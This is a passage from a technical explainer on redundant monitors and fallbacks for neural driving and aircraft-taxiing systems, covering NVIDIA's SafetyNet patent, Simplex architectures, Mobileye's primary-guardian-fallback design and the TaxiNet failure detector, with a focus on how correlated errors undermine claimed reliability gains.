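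The designers expect the difference in viewpoint to keep the two networks from missing the same hazards. In their example, each network misses 0.1% of hazardous situations, so the combination misses 0.1% × 0.1%, or 0.0001%. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, whereas two networks that never missed the same hazard would together miss none. The independence assumption failed for image classifiers. At an error correlation of 0.6, about that of the letter networks trained on separate data, the combined miss rate would be 600 times as high.

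The correlation between SafetyNet and PlanningNet may well be lower than 0.6, because they train on different tasks as well as different data, but Shirvani and colleagues did not measure it. The patent reports no experiments, so it gives no figures for how many hazards SafetyNet catches or how many false alarms it raises.

The patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it protects, cover two networks trained on the same data as well as two trained on different data, though different data is the preferred option in the description. The description also allows engineers to merge the planner and a monitor into one network with shared internal weights, where a single learned flaw could affect both the plan and the alarm.

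Shared inputs could cancel the benefit of separate training. SafetyNet may receive its list of objects from the same detectors as PlanningNet. If those detectors miss an overturned lorry, the list will show an empty road, and SafetyNet will rate it safe to keep driving, no matter how many crashes it was trained on. A separate source of detected objects would help more with this kind of failure than any amount of reckless driving in the training data, but Shirvani and colleagues mention one only as a possibility.

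### SimpleNet and CheckNet

The patent also describes two monitors that need less computation, SimpleNet and CheckNet. It rates how well the inventors expect each design to cover random hardware faults, such as a flipped bit, and systematic software faults, which come from the design or the training.

| Monitor | How it checks PlanningNet | Training data | Random hardware faults | Systematic software faults |
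|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | Computes a rougher answer and compares the two | Same as PlanningNet's | High | Low or very low |
| CheckNet | Tests whether the answer is plausible | Unrelated to PlanningNet's | Medium | Medium |
| SafetyNet | Rates the danger of the plan | Preferably different, with dangerous driving | High | High |

SimpleNet is not accurate enough to drive the car, but it can detect when a hardware fault causes large errors in PlanningNet's output. Its low rating for software faults is consistent with the classifier experiments, in which changing the architecture but not the data did not change the error correlation.

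CheckNet only has to check an answer, like the guard in Sha's sorting program. If PlanningNet marks part of the road as free, CheckNet can check for radar detections inside that area. Engineers can generate its training examples artificially. But when the two networks disagree, the system cannot determine which is wrong.

SafetyNet has the best ratings of the three but is the hardest to train. Shirvani and colleagues say its coverage of faults depends on its training, which they call the main area of complexity.

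### The two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, pairs a neural network with a more conventional system. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani, the company's head of automotive business, describes an end-to-end driving system that runs in parallel with a "classical safety stack". The end-to-end system learns the whole path from sensor data to driving plan. In its announcement of the CLA software, NVIDIA assigns "core driving" to this system, and redundancy and guardrails to the classical one. The car offers Level 2 assistance, so a human driver must watch the road and is the last fallback.

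Neither account explains how the car chooses between the two systems. A diagram in the product brief for Halos, NVIDIA's safety platform, has boxes labelled "Validated E2E Plan" and "Fallback Plan", with the word "or", and others labelled "Anomalies and Uncertainty" and "Safety Guardrails". The labels suggest that the end-to-end plan goes to the controls if it passes a check and that the modular stack's plan is used otherwise, but they do not show what the check consists of.

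In a June 2026 post about driverless taxis, NVIDIA describes the guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions" and includes automatic emergency braking among them. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* likewise pairs the company's Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks". If the CLA works the same way, its monitor follows rules, unlike SafetyNet. The "classical" stack may still contain neural networks, because it has its own perception module and such modules commonly use networks to recognise objects.

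Two secondhand reports add a little detail. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the company's driving software. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes a demonstration by Sarah Tariq, who heads NVIDIA's autonomous driving software. She said that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, and that this is usually the neural network's. Her description is the closest any of these accounts comes to a switching rule, but it doesn't explain how the car measures safety or weighs it against comfort.

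None of them includes a threshold, a count of takeovers or a rate of false alarms, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of alarms were correct or what share of errors were caught. The CLA earned the best overall score of the 49 models that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, assessed in 2025. That score covers crash protection and driver assistance for the whole car, so it does not show how much the second stack contributes.

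### The case for a monitor that engineers can verify

Many researchers want the monitor and the fallback to be simple enough to verify, so that safety does not depend on what any network has learned. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, apply the Simplex pattern to a neural controller on these terms. One of their examples is a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. From a speed *v* with maximum deceleration *a*, the rover stops within a distance of

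*v*² / (2*a*)

At 2 metres per second with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the rover's braking distance is 1 metre. The fallback works as long as this distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The monitor therefore rejects any command that could, within one time step, leave the rover without enough room to stop. Phan and colleagues call such a command unrecoverable. The check does not depend on the neural controller's training data, so the monitor and the controller cannot share mistakes learned from that data.

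In the original Simplex pattern, the fallback keeps control permanently after an alarm. Phan and colleagues let the neural controller learn from the alarm and regain control. While the fallback drives, the computer simulates what the neural controller would have done and penalises it for each unrecoverable command. In one version, the neural controller regains control once a simulation of the next several steps predicts no further alarm.

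They compared two ways of teaching a controller to balance a pendulum. In one, the system replaced every unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and trained the controller on the replacement. In the other, it trained the controller on the unrecoverable command, with a penalty attached. They tried both with two learning algorithms, for a million time steps each, and tested the controllers from 1,000 random starting positions. The controllers trained on replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every test, while those trained with penalties never did.

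The result supports NVIDIA's premise that a network can learn something from examples of dangerous behaviour that it cannot learn from good examples. But Phan and colleagues gave those examples to the primary network, which Shirvani and colleagues were reluctant to do because they feared overfitting. Balancing a pendulum is also much simpler than driving, so the result does not show whether a driving network could learn from both kinds of example.

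Nesti and colleagues built two physical versions, one with a pendulum on a rotating arm and one with a small rover that carried a camera and lidar. They ran the neural controller under an ordinary operating system, and the monitor and safe controller in an isolated part of the same chip. The safe controller could therefore also take over when the network's output arrived late or an attacker had compromised the ordinary operating system. They report that the fallback prevented failures caused by the neural controller in both machines. Their monitors did not test whether the network was uncertain or its input unfamiliar. They note that a neural network could also estimate the region in which the safe controller can recover, but they advise certifying that network before using it in a safety monitor.

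The main objection to verified monitors is that they intervene too often. Bansal and colleagues measured this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a verified lidar check that stops the car when the neural driver has missed an obstacle. To make the neural driver miss obstacles, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They also tested a version called Synergistic Simplex, whose check uses the neural driver's estimate of where the lanes are. This version brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. Each system made ten runs per scenario.

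| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| With lidar check | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| With lidar check and lane estimate | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The lidar check prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car in nine of ten runs with nothing in the way. Adding the lane estimate reduced this to three. In a separate simulator, Bansal and colleagues sent the locations of missed obstacles back to the planner so it could try again before the check forced a stop. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its own lane, whereas in CARLA no car with a lidar check had finished such a run.

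These were easy conditions, with stationary obstacles, clear weather, no traffic and working sensors. The guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, which covers much motorway driving, but it does not hold for a pedestrian stepping into the road.

### When a verified check uses a learned output

Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use some unverified network outputs, which are usually excluded. Bansal and colleagues allow an output only if it is independent of the protected function, meaning that neither feeds into the other. They treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent, and prove that the lidar check still covers every missed obstacle as long as the lane estimate is correct.

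If both detectors fail, the lane estimate makes the safety layer weaker. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a wrong lane estimate leads to a faulty driving command, *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the probability that a wrong lane estimate also misleads the lidar check. When both faults are present, the probability of a faulty command is

- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ for the neural driver alone
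- *f*₁ with the lidar check
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with the lidar check and the lane estimate

For instance, if *f*₁ = 0.5, *f*₂ = 0.9 and *f*₃ = 0.4, these probabilities are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.68. Bansal and colleagues accept the increase because the guarantee already excludes cars with a faulty lane estimate. Such a car might drift into oncoming traffic whatever the lidar check does.

How much this matters depends on how often the two faults occur together, which the definition of independence does not cover. In the experiment, one end-to-end model produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output feeds into the other, but a flaw in the shared part of the model could corrupt both at once. The verified check was supposed to remove the question of correlated errors, but using the lane estimate raises it again.

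NVIDIA's intention signal would fail even this lenient test, because it comes from the very network that SafetyNet monitors.

### What a verified check cannot judge

Supporters of learned monitors reply that a guarantee covers only the dangers that engineers can write down. Bansal and colleagues' check detects that an obstacle exists but not what it is, and it would not stop a car from running a red light. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the machine's full state, and they concede that reconstructing it from partial observations is error-prone. In a car that relies on cameras, a neural network usually supplies much of that state, so a verified rule about the distance to the nearest pedestrian still depends on a network to find the pedestrian.

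Shirvani and colleagues also argue that, for a car, writing out every combination of situation and action that leads to a hazard may be intractable. A network can generalise from examples instead. On a railway, engineers can list the dangerous combinations because trains keep to fixed routes. Interlocking, for example, prevents a signal from turning green while a train occupies the track ahead.

They also cite an Airbus system, installed on about 430 airliners by 2016, that assesses the landing eight times a second and warns the pilots if the aircraft is unlikely to stop on the runway. The system can recognise a bad landing without being able to land the aircraft, as SafetyNet is meant to recognise bad driving. The example supports the opposing argument at least as well, because engineers can measure speed, altitude, wind and the shape of the runway and put them into a formula, while a camera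 image of a street is much harder to reduce to such quantities.

The two kinds of monitor can work together, and one of the patent's claims adds a hand-written safety system alongside SafetyNet. It then matters which component can overrule the other. If a learned monitor can only add alarms to those of a verified check, its misses don't weaken the verified protection, although its false alarms are still a drawback. But if a learned output can cancel an alarm, as the lane estimate can in Synergistic Simplex, a mistake in it can remove protection the car would otherwise have had. Designers therefore need stronger evidence that a network is reliable if it can cancel alarms than if it can only raise them.

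### What the standards ask of a learned monitor

This argument centers on two standards. ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in production cars, and its strictest level, ASIL D, applies where a fault could easily lead to a life-threatening injury. DO-178C covers software in aircraft. Bansal and colleagues cite the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2011 edition of DO-178C, and they read both as prohibiting a safety layer from using information from unverifiable machine learning.

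On that reading, engineers must be able to verify a learned monitor, just as they must any other safety component. Bansal and colleagues judge that formal verification does not yet scale to the large networks in self-driving cars. Engineers might be able to verify a very small monitor of the kind that Biondi and colleagues proposed. A larger one could still raise additional alarms, but its designers could not rely on it to meet the safety requirement. Synergistic Simplex itself departs from this rule by using a learned lane estimate, and its proof of safety under stated assumptions is not a certificate.

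Shirvani and colleagues read ISO 26262 more favourably, as assuming that the primary function will occasionally make mistakes and concentrating on what happens when the system detects one. They propose splitting the ASIL D goal of not causing an accident into "drive the car" and "avoid accidents", with a separate network for each. This gives a learned monitor a role in the safety case, but they do not explain how engineers would show that the monitor is reliable enough for that role. Both readings come from designers defending their own systems, not from a regulator.

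NVIDIA's certificates for its current software do not settle the matter either. Kani says that the DriveOS 6.0 operating system conforms to ASIL D and that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland has assessed the driving software against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. On its product page, NVIDIA calls the perception and planning stack "safety-certified" but does not use the phrase for the end-to-end network beside it.

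## Mobileye's guardian, which chooses between two driving systems

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance chips and software to more than 50 carmakers, also uses a separate monitor to check the driving system, but its fallback is a second complete driving system. The monitor, which Mobileye calls the guardian, accepts or rejects the first system's output. If it rejects the output, the car follows the second system and keeps moving, whereas the car with Bansal and colleagues' lidar check stopped.

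### Three systems, three paths

Mobileye presents the arrangement as a generalisation of majority voting. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 talk by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, starts with a car that is following another. Three systems, based on camera, radar and lidar, each decide whether the car must brake hard. Braking whenever any one of them decides it must would triple the probability of unnecessary braking, according to *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, Driving Vision News' trade report on a later talk. If two of the three have to agree, no single error can cause a missed hazard or a needless stop.

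Three voters choosing between two options always produce a majority, but they may not when there are more options. In Mobileye's example, one system proposes turning left, another turning right and the third going straight on. A majority is also unlikely when three systems each draw the centre line of a lane, because they will almost never draw exactly the same one. Averaging the lines can be worse than picking one at random. If one path passes a barrier on the left and another passes it on the right, their average runs into the barrier.

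In the primary-guardian-fallback arrangement, the primary predicts where the lane is, the guardian checks whether that prediction is valid, and the fallback makes its own prediction. The car uses the primary's lane if the guardian accepts it and otherwise uses the fallback's lane, which nothing checks.

Suppose the car approaches roadworks where temporary yellow lines shift the lane 3 metres to the left, but the old white lines are still visible. The primary, which uses cameras, follows the white lines and draws a lane straight ahead. The guardian, which uses radar, only checks whether the primary's lane is clear. It finds a barrier across the lane 40 metres ahead and rejects the lane. The fallback, which uses lidar, has drawn a lane through the gap between the barriers, 3 metres to the left, and the car takes that one. If the guardian had missed the barrier, the car would have driven into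 it even though the fallback was right.

For a yes-or-no decision, the arrangement gives the same result as a majority vote. If the camera and the radar agree on whether to brake, the car follows them. If they disagree, the lidar's output must match one of them, and the car follows that one.

### Why it takes two failures

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz prove that if each of the three parts fails with probability at most *ε*, and the failures are independent, the whole system fails with a probability on the order of *ε*². The guardian fails if it accepts a bad lane or rejects a good one. The proof has four cases.

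| Primary | Guardian | Lane the car uses | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Primary's | Never |
| Right | Wrong | Fallback's | The fallback is wrong |
| Wrong | Right | Fallback's | The fallback is wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Primary's | Always |

The system fails only when at least two of its three parts fail. If the parts fail independently, each of the three possible pairs fails together with probability at most *ε*², so the system fails with probability at most 3*ε*². For *ε* = 0.001, this is 0.000003, or at most three failures per million decisions, compared with up to 1,000 for the primary alone.

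The theorem allows for many false alarms. If all three parts fail equally often, the guardian rejects good lanes about as often as the primary draws bad ones, so only about half of the alarms are real. Switching still helps because the fallback fails only 0.1% of the time. Even a much worse guardian would be useful with such a fallback. With the monitor from the overturned-lorry example, this fallback would reduce total harm to about 111 per million decisions, from 318 with the original fallback.

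### When the failures are correlated

Suppose instead that every pair of parts has an error correlation of *ρ* = 0.6, roughly the correlation between the letter classifiers Gottschalk and colleagues trained on separate data. Each pair then fails together with probability 0.0006, and the bound for the three pairs is 0.0018. The primary alone fails with probability 0.001, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the full system fails less often than the primary. The bound exceeds *ε* whenever the correlation is above about one third.

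The actual failure rate depends on how often all three parts fail at once. With these numbers, it could be as low as 0.0006 or as high as 0.0014. At 0.0014, the car would be safer with the primary alone, because the guardian and the fallback often fail together on inputs that the primary handles correctly. The guardian then rejects a good lane and the car switches to a bad one. The arrangement reduces failures only if the primary fails alone more often than the other two fail together while the primary is right.

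A correlation of 0.6 may be far too high an estimate for parts that use different sensors and, in the guardian's case, do a different task. Gottschalk and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between classifiers that viewed the same digits from different angles. With that correlation, the bound is 0.00072, a guaranteed improvement of a little over a quarter. A guaranteed tenfold improvement would require a correlation of about 0.03 or less.

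### Separate sensors and separate training

Mobileye tries to keep the correlation low by dividing its sensors. Many self-driving cars combine camera, radar and lidar data into a single model of the surroundings, a method called sensor fusion. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) instead describes two channels, one for cameras and one for radar and lidar, which each build their own model of everything around the car. Mobileye was running two fleets of test cars, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar, to make sure that either channel could drive alone. In the finished car, the camera channel is the main system and the other is the backup.

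There are good physical reasons for this. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the examples of mud on a camera lens and large metal plates on the road that confuse a radar, each of which affects only one channel. In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua compares the channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, and says that the probability of both crashing at once is in all likelihood the product of the separate probabilities. That is reasonable for software crashes, but a shared physical cause, such as falling into water, would make both phones fail together.

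Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also use a small mathematical model to argue for training a separate system for each sensor. In the model, the right answer is +1 or −1, and the radar and lidar signals each give it directly, with an error rate of *ε*. The camera signal has the same error rate, but the network must multiply three inputs to read it, which takes longer to learn. Three systems trained separately and combined by a vote easily reach an error on the order of *ε*². A single network trained on all the inputs stays at an error of *ε* for about *T*/*ε*, where *T* is the time needed to learn the camera signal on its own. With *ε* = 0.001, that is 1,000 times *T*.

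The likely reason is that the network learns the two easy signals first. After that, the camera signal matters only on the examples where radar and lidar disagree, about 2*ε* of the total, so the network has few examples to learn it from. The model is a good argument against relying on one large network to exploit every sensor. But it assumes that sensor errors are independent, so it is not evidence that this holds for real sensors.

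### How redundancy could reduce testing

Redundancy also matters to Mobileye because it is close to impossible to show by testing that a whole car has a very low failure rate. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set a target of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. They prove that a system that fails on average once in *N* hours has at least a 13% chance of running *N* hours without failing. A convincing test therefore needs more than 10⁹ hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles. Recording that much driving would take 3.3 million cars a year.

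For the sensing system, Mobileye proposes building three subsystems with different technologies and testing each one separately. Each subsystem decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the system follows the majority. A subsystem can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, called a "ghost" in the paper. A false alarm is hazardous if it makes the car brake hard with another car close behind.

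The argument does not need full independence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call two errors "one side *c*-approximate independent" if

P(both occur) ≤ *c* · P(first occurs) · P(second occurs)

The condition is one-sided because it sets only an upper limit on how often the errors coincide, so they may coincide less often than chance. If each subsystem has a probability of at most *p* for each kind of error, the vote misses a danger with probability at most 3*cp*². The same limit applies to ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6*cp*². For a target of 10⁻⁹, *p* can be around 10⁻⁵, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that testing each subsystem takes on the order of 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹.

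The saving depends on *c* being small. With *p* = 10⁻⁵, the limit of 6*cp*² meets the target only if *c* is at most about 1.7. Since *c* = 1 + *ρ*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *ρ* is the correlation, *ρ* must be at most about 0.000007. A correlation of 0.01 makes *c* about 1,000 and raises the limit to 600 times the target, though it would look almost like independence in the classifier experiments.

Confirming such a low correlation would cancel out the reduction in test data. Testing the subsystems separately shows how often each fails, but not how often they fail together. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that establishing near-independence would take nearly 4 million labelled pictures at *p* = 0.001 and about 40 billion at *p* = 10⁻⁵. The second figure is more than it would take to test the whole system, which the argument is meant to avoid. Engineers can therefore reduce the test to 10⁵ examples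 only if they accept independence on other grounds.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons for the assumption. Radar works well in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have trouble with bad weather but not with metal. Cameras and lidar are a harder case, because fog, heavy rain and snow affect both. But the camera is then likely to miss objects, while the lidar is likely to detect ghosts when its pulses reflect off particles in the air. Since the assumption applies to misses and ghosts separately, they argue, it is still likely to hold. They add that a lidar affected by fog will indicate that driving fast is dangerous, so the car will slow down, and a needless emergency stop at low speed does little harm.

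This defence makes a low correlation plausible, but it does not show whether the correlation is closer to 0.000007 or 0.01. It also deals mainly with weather and reflections, not unusual objects, which a network may fail to recognise even when the signal is clear.

Shashua's later target is less extreme. He estimates that American drivers have an accident with injuries about once every 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 driverless taxis, each driving five hours a day, would cover 500,000 hours daily. If the cars were ten times as safe as human drivers, the fleet would still have an accident every day, so he wants them to be 1,000 times as safe, with one failure in 50 million hours. If the two channels were independent and the system failed only when both failed in the same hour, each could fail about once in 7,000 hours. In its 2020 post, Mobileye accordingly refers to tens of thousands of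 hours of test data instead of millions.

### What different sensors still share

BMW used a similar argument for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains the argument with a simplified example. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. If their failures are independent, a two-out-of-three vote has an estimated failure probability of 0.000011. Testing the complete system to the same level would take about 100,000 encounters.

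In another example from Werling and colleagues, the camera, radar and lidar channels all use neural networks. The engineers train these on independent datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely, and they check the shared training software for errors. Werling and colleagues still do not treat the channels as independent. They write that using different sensor principles can often reduce the influence of common factors but cannot entirely eliminate it.

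Their example of a shared weakness is stationary objects. Radar and lidar algorithms sometimes have difficulty separating these from the background, so both may miss the same one. Suppose the camera detects the overturned lorry but radar and lidar both treat it as part of the background. In a majority vote, radar and lidar would outvote the camera, and the car would not brake. The car would also fail to brake with the camera as primary, the radar as guardian and the lidar as fallback, because the radar would reject the camera's correct decision and the lidar would replace it with a wrong one. Better sensors can reduce this particular risk. Driving Vision News reports that Mobileye's newer imaging radar can pick out a stationary vehicle under a bridge.

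Werling and colleagues measure how well each channel performs in a given scenario, such as one with a stationary obstacle, and combine the results in a statistical model of what depends on what. They stage rare scenarios on a test track because ordinary driving produces too few of them. This method takes more work than multiplying two failure rates, which assumes the channels fail independently, but it accounts for the dependencies that engineers know about.

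Some faults arise outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists calibration faults, which shift the measured positions of objects while every sensor still appears healthy, and software faults that freeze or delay the data before the car combines them. A calibration fault could make a guardian reject a good lane because the lane no longer lines up with the guardian's measurements.

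The channels may also share training labels. In their talk, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe an automatic labelling system for recorded drives. Its task is easier than the car's because it can use data from later in the drive and from an expensive lidar. If Mobileye trains both channels on these labels, both will learn the same labelling errors, whatever sensors they use. Both channels also pass their results through the same hand-written rules for safe distances and right of way, so an error in those rules would affect both.

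### The 2024 safety architecture

In November 2024 Mobileye published *A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Molnar, Granot, Shany and Shashua (authors as listed in AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*). The announcement, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), sets out two requirements. The car must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and it must avoid unreasonable risks, with the provider stating openly which risks it considers unreasonable.

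According to Driving Vision News, the architecture divides errors into four types, each with its own remedy. The hand-written driving rules address planning errors. Conventional functional safety covers faults that the car can identify, such as a broken sensor. Engineers look for errors that they can reproduce on a test track, such as failing to detect a baby lying on the road, and eliminate those that pose an unreasonable risk. The primary-guardian-fallback arrangement is for rare "black swan" errors, which engineers cannot easily predict or reproduce.

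A second driving system may catch errors that no one anticipated, so it is sensible to use one for them. But the two systems' independence is hardest to check for these errors, because engineers who cannot reproduce a failure in one system cannot test whether the other shares it.

According to Driving Vision News, three Mobileye products share a design that includes this arrangement. SuperVision requires the driver to keep watching the road, Chauffeur does not, and Drive is for driverless vehicles. As of January 2025, Mobileye planned to launch Chauffeur with Audi in 2027, for motorways at up to 130 km/h. The report puts the cost of Chauffeur at $4,500 to $6,000, about double that of SuperVision, partly because of the added radar, lidar and computing. In June 2026 Mobileye announced that it would also run its own driverless taxi service in an American city in 2027 (Gasgoo, *Mobileye announces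 plans for a vertically integrated Robotaxi service*, 2026). It would then compete with the carmakers that buy Drive (Popa, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, 2026).

Mobileye's safety methodology page still describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' separate probabilities. Neither that page nor the 2024 talk gives a measured correlation, a count of how often a guardian overruled a primary, or a rate of false alarms. Mobileye could not have measured the correlation with its two test fleets, because one had only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, so the two subsystems were never in the same situation at the same moment. It could begin to measure the correlation with a car that carries both subsystems and records both outputs.

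## An aircraft taxiing by camera with a learned failure detector

NVIDIA's patent and Mobileye's talk give no figures for how many errors a monitor catches. Researchers have measured this on a simpler task, in which an aircraft steers itself along a runway by camera. The primary network, TaxiNet, takes a picture from a camera on the right wing and estimates two quantities. The cross-track error is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle:

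*φ* = −0.74*p̂* − 0.44*θ̂*

Here *p̂* is the estimated cross-track error in metres and *θ̂* is the estimated heading error in degrees. The steering angle is also in degrees. If TaxiNet estimates that the aircraft is 3 metres right of the centreline and parallel to it, the steering angle is −2.2 degrees, a gentle turn to the left.

On one simulated runway, TaxiNet mistook a painted strip at the side for the centreline, and its wrong estimates steered the aircraft towards the strip and off the runway. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a second network to warn of such failures. It takes the same picture as TaxiNet and outputs the probability that the aircraft will leave the runway. They tested it in X-Plane, a flight simulator with realistic graphics, on a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 metres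 per second.

### Labelling pictures by where the aircraft ends up

Each training picture needed a label for whether TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway from that position. Gupta and colleagues obtained the labels from reachability analysis, which works out the states from which a machine will enter a forbidden region. A state here consists of the aircraft's sideways position, its distance along the runway and its heading. For each starting state *x*, the analysis computes the smallest margin to the runway edge over the next *T* seconds:

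*V*(*x*) = min (*B* − |*p*|)

In this formula, *p* is the true cross-track error and *B* is the distance from the centreline to the edge, which is 10 metres at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. If the aircraft comes within 2 metres of the edge and then recovers, *V* is 2. If it ends up half a metre past the edge, *V* is −0.5. The states where *V* is zero or less make up the unsafe set, and every picture taken in one of them counts as a failure.

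Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, estimate that simulating a million runs would take about 70 days, because the simulator has to render a new picture at each moment of each run. In the 2023 study, the researchers instead rendered one picture for each of about a million states on a grid over the runway and recorded TaxiNet's steering command. An algorithm then worked backwards from the runway edge. In effect, it marked the states from which the recorded command leads off the runway within a moment, then the states that lead to those, and so on, back to 8 seconds before the aircraft leaves the runway.

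Gupta and colleagues did this for three runways at 9 am and 9 pm, under clear and overcast skies, which made twelve unsafe sets. They then drew 20,000 random states for each combination and rendered the pictures, giving 240,000 training examples without hand labeling. The 2024 study replaced the grid with a neural network that learned to approximate *V* over 10 seconds, with the time of day and cloud cover among its inputs. Each calculation took about 15 hours instead of 19, and the saving should grow for machines with more complicated states, but the labels then contain the approximating network's errors.

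### Why large estimation errors make poor labels

Gupta and colleagues tried a simpler method, which labels a picture as a failure whenever TaxiNet's estimate is far from the truth, and found that its labels are wrong in both directions. From some states, TaxiNet made a large error but the aircraft stayed on the runway, probably because the steering formula corrected the mistake as better estimates came in. From others, a small error led to further errors that took the aircraft off the runway. Raising or lowering the limit on acceptable error did not solve the problem.

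A monitor trained on estimation errors would therefore raise needless alarms in some places and miss failures in others. Labels from reachability analysis avoid this because they depend on how the whole aircraft moves, given its speed, steering formula and distance from the edge. But the labels apply to only one system. If engineers retrained TaxiNet or changed the taxiing speed, the unsafe set would change and they would have to recompute the labels.

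Gupta and colleagues also tried using disagreement between networks as an alarm. They trained five versions of TaxiNet that differed only in their random starting values, and flagged a picture when the five estimates varied too much. In one group of unsafe states, all five estimates were wrong but varied too little to trigger the alarm. Near the middle of the runway, the networks disagreed in states from which the aircraft was safe. The result fits the experiments on letters and photographs, in which a different initialiser left the error correlation unchanged.

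Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a method that flags a picture when TaxiNet's internal response to it is unlike its responses to the training pictures. This method worked better than the five networks but still misjudged many states on the left half of the runway.

### Results at new airports and a new time of day

Both studies tested the monitor in the late afternoon or evening, times of day that were not in its training data. Three of the test runways had been used in training, and two, at Newark and San Francisco, were new. The table gives results for clear skies, with the 2024 monitor at two alarm thresholds, 0.5 and 0.019. "Caught" is the share of failure pictures that raised an alarm, and "correct" is the share of all pictures that the monitor classified correctly.

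| Runway | 2023 caught | 2023 correct | 2024 caught (0.5) | 2024 correct (0.5) | 2024 caught (0.019) | 2024 correct (0.019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | 91.5% | 95.9% | 98.8% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | 97.4% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Eielson, Alaska | 93.2% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Newark (new) | 96.3% | 96.3% | 95.3% | 94.9% | 98.1% | 89.0% |
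| San Francisco (new) | 90.3% | 89.7% | 99.4% | 84.8% | 99.9% | 72.3% |

The 2023 monitor missed between 3% and 10% of failures, and the 2024 monitor missed fewer on every runway except Newark at the 0.5 threshold. The two studies are not strictly comparable because they used different look-ahead times and computed their labels differently. Both monitors did well for networks operating at an unfamiliar time of day, but the monitor was much less accurate in San Francisco, where the 2024 version caught a high share of failures by raising many false alarms.

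Neither study gives a false alarm rate, but the other figures limit what it can be. If *u* is the share of test pictures that are failures, *s* the share of failures caught and *e* the share of all pictures classified wrongly, the share of safe pictures that raise a false alarm is

*a* = [*e* − *u*(1 − *s*)] / (1 − *u*)

In San Francisco, with the lower threshold, the monitor misclassified 27.7% of pictures and missed almost no failures, so its false alarm rate was at least 27.7% of safe pictures. That rate would be about 37% if a quarter of the pictures were failures, which is about the share Gupta and colleagues report for one case at Grant County. On the same assumption, the 2023 monitor's false alarm rate ranged from about 1% in Alaska to about 10% in San Francisco.

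These rates apply to random positions all over the runway, not to an ordinary taxi run. Most of the monitor's mistakes were on pictures from states near the boundary of the unsafe set, where two pictures can look almost identical even though only one leads to a failure. An aircraft that keeps to the centreline would seldom enter these states, so it might have fewer false alarms. But it would also have far fewer real failures, so the share of alarms that are correct could still be low.

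The monitor picked up some patterns that the researchers had previously found only by studying failures one at a time. It flagged pictures with the painted markings that TaxiNet confuses with the centreline. It also flagged some scenes by day but not by night, which was correct because the centreline lights help TaxiNet at night.

Yellow lines on one test runway caused TaxiNet to fail, and the monitor predicted those failures poorly. The monitor had the same weakness as TaxiNet, even though it was trained on a different task with different labels. More training on failures from its three training runways would not have helped, because none of them had yellow lines.

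### Choosing the alarm threshold

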